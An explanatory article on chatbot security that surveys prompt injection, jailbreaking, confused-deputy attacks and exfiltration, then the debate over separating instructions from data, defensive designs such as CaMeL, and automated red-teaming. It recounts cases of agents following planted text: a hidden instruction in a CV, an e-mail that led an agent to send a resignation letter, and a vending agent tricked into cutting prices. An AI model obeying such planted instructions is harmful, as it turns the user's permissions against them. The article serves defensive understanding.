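# Security risks of AI chatbots in public use

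## How a chatbot is put together and which of its security problems are new

A chatbot is a program that people use by writing or talking to it in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on text that produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The product also includes standing instructions, a memory of earlier conversations, filters, and tools, which are functions the model can call to search the web, read email or send a message. The word "chatbot" refers to this whole product, not just the model.

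The developer makes the model, the operator builds a product on it, and the user talks to the product. The developer and operator are often the same company. Strangers who write the web pages, reviews or e-mails that the chatbot reads matter just as much for security, although they have no dealings with the other parties. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as plain text, so a stranger's text can end up working as instructions.

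### One request from start to finish

Suppose a furniture shop runs a chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. A customer, Ana, asks whether her table will arrive on Friday and wants the delivery moved to Monday if it won't.

Before Ana types anything, the context, which is everything the model reads before answering, already contains text. The developer may have put messages at the top. The shop's system prompt comes next. It opens every conversation with standing instructions, such as to be polite and promise no refunds, and lists the tools the model can use. If Ana has used the chatbot before, the product may add saved notes about her. Her question follows. The shop's software may then search its help pages and customer reviews for passages that resemble the question and add the best matches to the context, a step called retrieval.

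The software turns all of this into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. The context includes a description of a tool for looking up orders, with the syntax for calling it, and the model first produces a call to that tool. The model cannot look anything up itself, so the surrounding software detects the call, runs the lookup, appends the result to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The result gives a delivery date of Saturday, along with a note that the courier's driver typed. The model then produces a second call, which moves the delivery, and perhaps a third, which mails a confirmation. The loop continues until the model generates a message marked as the end of its turn, which Ana reads. A chatbot that works through a long series of such calls with little supervision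 of each step is called an agent.

The message types in this example follow OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. (OpenAI uses "developer" for the customer who builds on its models, here the operator.) The people who write the context and the people who can see it are rarely the same:

| Text in the context | Who supplies it | Who can usually see it |
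|---|---|---|
| Developer's system messages | The developer | The developer; operator and user may not know they exist |
| Operator's system prompt | The operator | The operator, seldom the user |
| Memory | The product, from earlier conversations | Differs between products |
| User's message | The user | The user and the operator |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever wrote them, strangers included | The operator; the user often sees only the answer |
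| Tool results | An outside program, and whoever wrote the data in it | The operator, and in some products the user |
| Hidden reasoning | The model | The developer; others get a summary at most |
| Earlier answers | The model, though an operator can also insert text in its name | The user and the operator |

Ana wrote one line of this text and will see two or three lines. In a very long conversation, she may not know which parts the model still uses. ChatGPT, for example, drops part of the history when the text exceeds what the model can process, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material.

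Because one text can have so many authors, OpenAI ranks their instructions to determine which ones the model should follow. The application labels each message with its source, and the model cannot change the label. Fixed rules that OpenAI writes into the Spec come first, then its system messages, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, then defaults that the circumstances can override. Tool results, quoted passages and text marked as untrusted have no authority unless someone ranked higher has delegated it to them. Without that delegation, the model should treat the driver's note and the reviews only as information.

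The retrieval step has a weakness. OpenAI says the user label also covers any data an application wants to give the model, and unquoted text under that label counts as a possible instruction. If a shop pastes in reviews under that label without marking them as quoted or untrusted, a reviewer's text has the same authority as Ana's.

OpenAI trains its models to follow the ranking, but the surrounding software does not enforce it. The company concedes in the same document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and it lists following malicious instructions hidden in a website among the ways an assistant can go wrong. This edition dates from October 2025. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the version of 29 October 2026 has an updated chain of command and a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other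 context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

### Five terms, and a quarrel over two of them

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chatbot. For example, someone gives a translation bot a sentence that asks for a joke, and the bot tells a joke instead of translating the sentence. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the chatbot but plants the text in something it will read. For example, a recipe page includes a line asking AI assistants to praise the author's cat, and a user who asks for a summary of the recipe also gets praise for the cat.

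A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model give help that its developer has told it to refuse. For example, a user who gets a model to say a mild swear word has jailbroken it if its developer trained it never to swear.

Two other terms are older than chatbots. A confused deputy is a program that has privileges and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. For example, a stranger could send a calendar invitation with instructions in the description, and the recipient's assistant, which has permission to edit the calendar, could follow them and rename every meeting. Exfiltration means moving data out of a system to someone who should not have it, as when an assistant includes its owner's shopping list in a reply to a stranger's e-mail.

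One attack can involve several of these. For example, an e-mail with planted text is an indirect prompt injection, the assistant that acts on it with its owner's permissions is a confused deputy, and sending the mailbox's contents outside the organization is exfiltration. The web security survey *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) accordingly puts prompt injection in a class called instruction injection and confused-deputy attacks.

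Sources disagree about what jailbreaking is and whether it counts as prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison, who made the term "prompt injection" popular, complained in a post of March 2024 that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection needs an application that joins trusted text from its builder to untrusted text from someone else, so a user merely arguing with a model does not qualify. An earlier edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of attacks on AI counted jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. The present edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), heads the chapter "Direct Prompting Attacks", though its index still has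 prompt injection as the only entry under misuse. The UK government's guidance page *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, describes jailbreaking both as an attempt to reach the model's internal workings and as a way around safety constraints, and the two descriptions fit badly together.

Willison's distinction is more useful because it separates attacks by who is harmed. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's rules, whereas an indirect injection usually harms the user, who may never learn of it. A count of "prompt injections" that combines the two could consist mostly of thefts or mostly of bored people teasing a chatbot.

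### How the flaw got its name

Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, a small American AI safety company, found that text placed inside a classification task could override the task on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. According to Preamble's own account, *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), he reported this to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, received an acknowledgement within half an hour and sent more examples the next day. Preamble kept the report private until 22 September. The company has an interest in having been first, but Jose Selvi of the security firm NCC Group gives the same order of events in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022).

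Ten days after that first e-mail, and apparently without knowing of it, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether an attack like SQL injection on databases was possible against services built on GPT-3, and used the phrase "prompt-injection attack". Few people noticed the tweet. On 11 September 2022 the researcher Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in it instead. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", which is still used. He later credited @himbodhisattva's tweet with coining the term.

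Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection. Websites used to build database commands by inserting a visitor's input directly into prepared code in the query language SQL. A visitor who typed SQL into the name field could make the database run it, and could even delete the list of customers. Programmers solved this by passing the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Willison saw that people were building products on GPT-3 in the same way, by inserting users' input into instructions written in English, and he hoped for the same solution. By April 2023 he thought this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of the models of the time.

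The flaw posed modest risks in 2022. Strangers could make a product say silly or offensive things or repeat its system prompt, which a young company might regard as its trade secret. Within days of Willison's post, Twitter users had done both to a recruitment firm's bot. OpenAI had known of the problem for four months by then, but Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* explains that there was no quick, easy fix and that the flaw was still there when others found it.

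### What worried researchers before chatbots

People were attacking AI systems long before they could hold a conversation. Most of that work concerns what NIST calls predictive AI, which assigns an input a category or a number.

The most famous attack is evasion. An image classifier scores each possible label for a picture, and an attacker looks for small changes to the picture, often ones a person would overlook, that give a different label the highest score. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a classifier labeled as speed limit signs, self-driving cars that swerved into the oncoming lane, and people in glasses whom a high-security system misidentified.

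Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips altered examples into the training data so that the finished system has learned something false or reacts to a secret trigger. An outsider can do this because developers collect much of their data from the open web. Barrett, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, the report of a workshop at Google, cite studies in which altering a small percentage of the samples was enough to poison a web-sized dataset.

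In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training a second model on the pairs. The owner loses exclusive use of an expensive model, and the attacker gains a private copy on which to practise evasion attacks. Membership inference also relies on the model's answers, but it targets a person's privacy. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an attacker who has someone's record can estimate whether it was in the training set. If the set came from patients of a cancer clinic, evidence that the record was included also suggests that the person has had cancer.

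Chatbots share some of these security problems with earlier kinds of AI. In the index of NIST's catalogue, poisoning and membership inference appear under both predictive AI and generative AI, which produces text or images. Evasion and model extraction appear only under predictive AI, although jailbreaking resembles evasion. Generative AI has its own entries for extracting the system prompt, leaking information from users' interactions, compromising connected resources, and the two forms of prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal and list prompt injection under four headings: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output, breaching privacy, and misuse. Unlike an altered stop sign, which has one use, instructions given to a model can serve a different goal each time.

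Singh and colleagues tried to match ten leading risks of language models, from a list kept by the web security group OWASP, to weaknesses in a standard catalogue of software flaws, and found matches for nine. The exception was misinformation, which stems from what models generate rather than from a classical programming fault. Some of the matches are thin, which weakens the case for calling the problems old. One of the catalogue entries listed for prompt injection is specific to language models, and Singh and colleagues still count system prompt leakage and excessive autonomy among the risks that fall outside conventional web security. They note that older surveys of web security assume software that processes input predictably and has clear boundaries between what it trusts and what it doesn't, neither of which is true of a chatbot.

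### What chatbots added

Evasion generally takes some mathematics or many trial queries, but anyone who can write a sentence can attempt prompt injection. Because the attack is in ordinary language, it also has no telltale punctuation for a filter to search for. The UK guidance warns that such text can be creative, discreet and hard to detect.

The input is also open-ended. A stop-sign classifier has one task and a fixed list of answers, so an attacker can at worst make it choose the wrong one. With a language model, adversaries can "manipulate the task itself", as Barrett and colleagues put it. Testers cannot try every request that millions of strangers might make, in every wording. Barrett and colleagues give the example of asking a model for six plus seven, and then asking whether six plus seven is thirteen. The two answers should agree, but in 2023 users could not count on that.

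Chatbots also store private information that people tell them. OpenAI mentions hundreds of millions of users, and a single account can hold health worries, draft contracts and a year of notes in memory. A classifier that sorts photographs keeps nothing comparable. Even protective measures can increase the amount of stored data. Barrett and colleagues discuss one method of detecting AI-written text that requires the provider to store the model's outputs in a database and search it for matches, and they warn that storing conversations this way could raise serious privacy concerns.

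The ability to act came later than the other parts and probably matters most. A model that only talks can embarrass its operator, but one with tools can also send e-mails or delete files, and OpenAI warns in the Spec that some such actions are difficult or impossible to reverse. The Google workshop's example was ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023 that planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts. Its makers foresaw abuse and built in checks for known chemical weapons and explosives. Barrett and colleagues thought it still had a large attack surface, because an attacker could aim an injection at any part of the software around the model, and one failure could set off others.

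Finally, people believe what chatbots tell them. Barrett and colleagues describe a New York lawyer whose court filing cited six cases that ChatGPT had made up. No attack was involved, but an attacker who gains control of a chatbot's answer benefits from the same trust in fluent, well-organised replies. A reader who would delete a clumsy scam e-mail may act on the same advice from an assistant.

### The Google workshop of 2023

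Google, Stanford University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison held the workshop on 27 June 2023, seven months after the launch of ChatGPT, and the report came out in January 2024. The report describes generative AI as a dual-use problem, meaning that the same technology serves good and harmful ends. It compares generative AI to the synthesis of ammonia, which led to modern fertiliser and also chemical weapons, and to encryption, which protects stored files and also lets criminals hold them to ransom.

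The participants asked how attackers could use generative AI and how defenders should respond, so their list begins with attacks that people carry out using a model: well-written phishing mail for a particular victim, fake images, and automated malware. Weaknesses of the models themselves come second, and prompt injection is mentioned only briefly, under cyberattacks and under unpredictability. Readers in 2026 will find this emphasis odd, but it made more sense when few chatbots could do anything except talk.

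The authors gave more space to recognising AI-written text than to any other defence, and their assessment was discouraging. One detector, which looks for a hidden statistical mark in the text, caught 97% of samples, but only 15% after another program had paraphrased them five times. It was set to wrongly flag human writing 1% of the time. For safety in general, they recommended several layers of defence: training the model, filtering its inputs and outputs, and hiring people to attack the system before others do. They thought perfect protection would be extremely hard to achieve. They also warned that their view leaned towards that of the people present, and predicted several years of uncertainty about whether attackers or defenders would gain the advantage.

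### Where people disagree

Some of that uncertainty is about whether models can be made to keep instructions separate from the other text they read. Four days after he proposed the name "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat this. If he is right that models cannot be made to separate the two, operators should build every product on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. OpenAI, with its ranking of instructions, is betting that training can prevent many of them. That approach doesn't require a perfect model, as long as failures are so rare and the developer fixes them so quickly that attackers gain little. Barrett and colleagues quote an old security saying that a defender has to be right every time and an attacker only once, which helps explain why the two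 sides often fail to address each other's arguments. The harm a single successful attack can do depends on what the chatbot can access.

Others doubt that security work should focus on the model. Several of the risks that Singh and colleagues list are ordinary engineering faults, such as passing a model's output unchecked to another program or giving an assistant more permissions than its job requires. An operator can correct these without changing the model. If they cause most of the damage, whether prompt injection can be cured matters less, and money spent on that question might do more good in ordinary maintenance.

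Chatbots are also hard for regulators to check because they keep changing. Barrett and colleagues complained that governments often made policy without enough regard for how fast the technology was moving, and thought this could not continue. According to the UK guidance, developers do not patch a language model overnight as they would ordinary software, but the packages, models and pipelines around a product keep changing. Tests and safeguards that worked with one version of a model rarely carry over in full to the next, so a chatbot's certification may be out of date within months.

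## The view that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Willison, a programmer, wrote in 2022 that he had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. Three years later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, took much the same position. In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix the flaw as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees about today's models. They argue that nobody can promise the next attack will fail and that operators should build their products accordingly, though none of them claims that most attacks succeed.

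### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. When a website looks up a customer by name, the command contains a placeholder for the name. The name can't change the command's structure, so the database can only compare the visitor's text with the names in its table. Because this defence doesn't depend on recognising attacks, it also stops ones that no one has thought of yet.

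The fix works because a database carries out instructions but only stores or compares data. A language model processes all text the same way, by predicting the next token from the tokens so far. Labels such as "system" or "tool result" change how likely each continuation is, but nothing fixes the structure of the command so that the remaining text can only supply values. David C sees the usual defences (detecting attacks, training models to put instructions first, marking which text is data) as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it.

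His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter regards the whole CV as data, but the model receives a single sequence containing both requests, and its training makes it more likely, but not certain, that it will follow the recruiter's. The labels may also be less effective than they appear. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models identify the speaker by how a text sounds rather than by its label.

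Putting instructions and data in separate fields is evidently not enough to prevent prompt injection. Niel Thiart pointed out to Willison in 2022 that one GPT-3 model already took them as separate parameters, yet attackers could still inject instructions through the data field.

Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the problem with the American telephone network of the 1960s, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. People made free calls using a toy whistle from a cereal box. AT&T changed the tones and tried to keep them secret, but the weakness lasted until a new system, introduced in the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier doesn't think the same fix is possible for today's models, because they are designed to let text change what they do. People routinely ask an assistant to fill in a form according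 to the notes at the top, for example, whereas a database never needs to treat a customer's name as an instruction. He does expect that a researcher will someday find a way to separate instructions from data.

### A proof, and how much it proves

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove the argument formally. Under their strict standard, a model's decisions to refuse, call a tool or write to memory may depend on what an untrusted text means, but never on its wording or encoding.

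A language model can separate trusted from untrusted text perfectly only if its internal representations of the two never overlap. If an observer sees a representation and must guess whether the text is trusted, when both answers are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of trusted and untrusted representations, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The two overlap a lot at the input, because a word like "write" is represented by the same numbers whoever wrote it. Between 62% and 82% of the vocabulary in a collection of system prompts, depending on the model family, also appeared in ordinary users' messages. Untrusted text also has to reach the parts of the model that produce its decisions, or the model could not answer questions about it. Training covers only a limited number of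 the endless possible wordings, and good behaviour on those does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds. For the deeper layers of the model, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and support the assumption with measurements on one small model. Their argument about training applies to anything that learns from examples, including spam filters. In the last step of the proof, they conclude that a model will fail because nobody can guarantee that it won't. That doesn't follow, because a model might behave well on every wording without anyone being able to certify it. The two small models they tested refused all five kinds of attack. The theorem therefore supports the NCSC's claim about guarantees but doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. It also doesn't cover systems in which something outside the model authorises the tool calls.

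### The "inherently confusable" deputy

David C would rather people treat the model as a confused deputy than think of prompt injection as a kind of code injection. Programmers normally fix a confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out and use only that party's permissions. A model can't reliably do this, so he calls it "inherently confusable". It generates each tool call from its whole context, with no record of whose text prompted the call.

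An operator who accepts this view has to plan for the model mistaking data for instructions. David C measures the possible damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". This is milder than a ban, but it does rule out some uses, likely including an agent that reads invoices from strangers and pays them without further checks.

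He also advises operators against using lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can reword endlessly, and against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Logs are more useful, since attackers usually need several tries and failed tool calls may reveal them. He worries about timing because of SQL injection, which researchers described in the 1990s but which peaked around 2010, once much of the web relied on databases. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, as they did with databases.

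### Fixed rules outside the model

The NCSC's preferred safeguards are deterministic, meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the text. The simplest, which came out of a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to send mail from your account, so a model that has read the stranger's e-mail shouldn't have that right either. The rule is severe because it treats everything the model produces after reading untrusted text as the attacker's work. Willison (2025) defends that assumption in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

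His post discusses *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with the current kind of model, and ask what more limited agents can safely do. They argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that approach this goal to different degrees.

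| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results; a hostile request can only pick from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an e-mail |
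| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and acts; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Falsify what the reading model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, and ordinary software runs it | Change the values that pass through the program |
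| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's text after turning it into a query | Influence the query |

### An assistant that reads strangers' mail

Maria runs a small museum. Her AI assistant can search her mailbox, open her files and send mail. She tells it that a teacher wrote this morning about a school visit, and asks it to send the teacher the price list. Somebody has planted text in the teacher's e-mail.

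If one model does everything, it has access to all its tools while it reads the e-mail. By David C's measure, this lets a stranger use Maria's search and send tools.

Under the privilege-drop rule, the software withdraws those tools as soon as the model opens the e-mail. The model can still summarise it or draft a reply. The summary may be false, but no information gets out unless Maria sends it. She also has to find the price list herself, which is most of what she wanted help with.

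A model that plans first lists the steps from Maria's request alone: find the e-mail, take the teacher's address from it, open the price list, and send it to that address. Text planted in the e-mail can't add a step, such as a search for contracts, but it can change the address. The dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, has the same weakness. Its planning model never reads the e-mail and handles the address only as a named variable. A second model, which has no tools, fills in that variable, and planted text can get it to put in the wrong address. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

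Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out this gap in 2025 and designed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to close it. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the planning model writes its steps as a short program in a restricted form of Python, which a purpose-built interpreter runs. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from a tagged value inherits the tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might always allow reading mail but allow sending it only to a trusted recipient. The teacher's address came from a stranger's e-mail, so the interpreter stops and asks Maria. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of CaMeL, explains that keeping the models apart protects the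 plan, while the tags protect the values that move through it.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't solve prompt injection. Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and people who must approve one action after another start approving everything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that checking a message is easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice interface, and that even an attentive user could miss data hidden in a reply.

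Maria's request was also an easy case. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a mail assistant will very rarely need untrusted text to determine its actions or their order. Yet one of their own sample requests is to reply with whatever information the sender wants. The steps are fixed (read, search, reply), but a stranger chooses what the assistant searches for and then receives the result. A list of trusted recipients doesn't help if the user has asked for a reply to the attacker. The interpreter would need another rule about which documents may go to whom, and Maria would have to think of it beforehand.

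### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in teams of agents, where one agent hands out parts of a job to others. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This was partly because the planning model must write code to handle results it hasn't seen, and CaMeL needed full descriptions of what every tool returns before it worked reasonably well. The researchers set no security policies, so these figures don't reflect any tasks that Maria's rule about recipients would have blocked.

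On a separate benchmark of planted instructions, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Almost all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so these results suggest that adding CaMeL would make it complete fewer tasks without making it more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against that conclusion because the benchmark's attacks may be weaker than those of an adaptive attacker, and large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks against every leading model it covered.

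The attacks that still got through CaMeL all exploited the same gap. An agent can paste untrusted text into a request to another agent, which then treats the whole request as its user's instructions. SQL injection relies on the same confusion of data with instructions, but here it happens between agents, so protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving every request separate slots for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction slot. This is close to what Willison wished for in 2022, except that ordinary software, rather than the model, keeps the slots apart. No attack succeeded after the fix, which lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points.

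CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because the programs it generates are longer than ordinary tool calls. But *AutoDojo* (2026) found that CaMeL and a similar design called ROPE resisted attacks best. Both restrict where the inputs to a tool may come from, whereas attackers can always respond to a filter that looks for hostile wording by changing their wording.

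### Building the boundary into the model

Other researchers are trying to change the model itself. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a change to attention, the calculation that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. A model runs many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. Software outside the model labels each token as trusted or untrusted, and training sets separate multipliers between 0 and 1 for the different labels in each head. Heads that matter for following instructions can then give untrusted text less weight, while others still process its content. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this requires training only 46,080 numbers.

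The highest success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 97% to 10% on the model GPT-OSS-20B and from 99% to 1% on Llama-3.3-70B. Scores on ordinary question-answering tests hardly changed. These are large gains, but a multiplier near zero does not block every attack. Attackers with full access to GPT-OSS-20B's internals could still succeed half the time if they used about three times as much computing power as before.

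An earlier design, ASIDE, gives untrusted text a different numerical form from the first layer onwards. Pant and colleagues cite it as an early example of the kind of separation their theorem would not cover. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, ASIDE completed only 10% of the tasks on a standard agent benchmark because it struggled to produce usable tool calls. They were testing a rival to their own design, but the result suggests that a model can have the right structure and still not be useful as an assistant.

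### If attacks are rare, or people are no better

Attacks may rarely succeed even when nothing guarantees that they will fail. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to e-mail his assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and extract a secret from it. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. Willison, writing about the challenge in June, accepted that developers' training has made these attacks much harder. The result implies a success rate below about one in 2,000, but only for similar attempts, and the greater concern is an attacker with a better method. Willison still advises against deploying any system where an injection could do irreversible damage. When Anthropic reported in August that its coding agent had withstood every attack in a test it had commissioned, he said he would love to believe it and asked for more independent confirmation.

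His older argument is that 99% is a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the other 1%. If each hostile e-mail independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 500 has a 99% chance of at least one success. If each has a one in 100,000 chance, the attacker's chance falls to 0.5%. Whether the risk is tolerable depends on what the assistant can do and how many strangers can write to it. The argument for fixed limits is therefore strong where one success would be a disaster, but much weaker where the worst outcome is a silly reply. In that case, the tasks that can no longer be completed under CaMeL may matter more than the protection it provides.

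A reader commenting on Schneier's 2024 essay pointed out that people can be deceived too, yet employers trust them with keys and company credit cards. OpenAI similarly compares prompt injection to scams. Schneier replied that it matters how many mistakes AI assistants make, and also whether they are the same kinds human assistants make, which employers have had millennia to learn about.

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, Schneier and Raghavan give a fuller answer. A worker at a drive-through window won't hand over the cash drawer because a customer slips the request into an order. The worker can tell from instinct, social norms and training that something is off, and can ask the boss when in doubt. They argue that models lack this reflex to interrupt themselves and are far more gullible than people. The claim that models are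 so gullible already looks dated, given 6,000 failed e-mails. The point about asking the boss holds up better. Because staff can be fooled, businesses also use procedures and approvals, which is roughly what the NCSC wants for chatbots.

Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "unsolvable", but a few sentences later they say they don't know whether anyone can build a model that takes commands and untrusted text through the same channel and is immune to the attack. The second statement fits the evidence better. They think that, for now, an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. At a drive-through, they would give up smart and use a model trained narrowly on food orders that passes everything else to a manager. CaMeL instead makes an agent somewhat slower and reduces the number of tasks it completes, although the reduction is smaller with stronger models.

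## The view that training and fast repair can make attacks rare

Companies that build chatbots mostly accept that nobody can guarantee stopping every attack. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. It still expects to keep lowering the real risk by finding new attacks before criminals do and fixing its products quickly. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also calls the problem far from solved and combines training with several other safeguards.

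The argument is largely that attacks can be made to take more effort than they are worth. If a criminal needs three weeks to devise an injection and it stops working two days after its first use, most criminals will turn to something easier. OpenAI also thinks it can search for weaknesses better than an outsider can, because it has full access to its own models, knows its own defences and has far more computing power. An attacker still needs only one success, but has to find a weakness that OpenAI missed.

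### OpenAI's cycle of discovery and repair

OpenAI described its method in connection with Atlas, its web browser. In agent mode, ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types in the browser as the user would, often while logged in to the user's accounts. An attacker who gains control of it could forward e-mails, send money or delete files.

The cycle begins with an automated tester, a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). The tester drafts a piece of planted text and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the text and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The tester uses the record to revise its draft, and repeats this several times before submitting a final version. Outsiders can't copy the procedure exactly because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's reasoning. According to the company,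 some of the resulting attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that neither its human testers nor outside researchers had reported.

Engineers then train a new version of the agent on these attacks, giving priority to the ones that still work. They also use the records to find weaknesses outside the model, which they fix by changing the monitoring, the safety instructions in the context or the surrounding software. When criminals attack real users, OpenAI can have the tester imitate their methods and run the same cycle.

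OpenAI published one of the tester's discoveries as a demonstration. The tester placed an e-mail with planted instructions in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the e-mail, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply. OpenAI used the attack to strengthen Atlas, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the updated agent detects the planted text and asks the user how to proceed.

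That is one repair, for an attack the company had found itself. OpenAI's post doesn't give the time between discovery and repair, which is odd because the strategy depends on speed.

### A larger tester

Models trained on a fixed collection of attacks quickly learn its patterns but remain vulnerable to attackers who try something else. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a tester meant to supply a much larger and more varied stream of attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that the company trained the tester and a group of defending models against each other. GPT-Red earned a reward when a valid attack worked. Defenders earned a reward when they resisted the attack and finished the original task, so they could not earn rewards by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to produce new ones.

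Using several defenders was important because, in early experiments with only one, the tester often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues also let GPT-Red change only what a real outsider might control, such as one search result or a few downloaded files.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. To test whether the training carried over to new situations, Wallace and colleagues excluded entire types of task from it, including all work by coding agents. GPT-5.6 became more resistant on those tasks too, which is good evidence that it learned more than how to resist the specific attacks it had seen. However, it still resisted only between half and 89% of attacks in these deliberately hard tests. Successful attacks were therefore much more common than the developers hope to make them, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

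GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory. Andon Labs built an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the result.

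Developers have given different accounts of whether people or programs make better testers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. The following July, *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that OpenAI's automated tester succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier public contest, against 13% for the human participants. The program is clearly better at working through a given scenario. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses, which is a good reason to use both.

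*PIPETTE* (2026), a November paper on combining an automated attacker with this kind of training, reports that the combination is now common practice in the industry. OpenAI also credits new training with making GPT-6 Astra significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The layers and what each can miss

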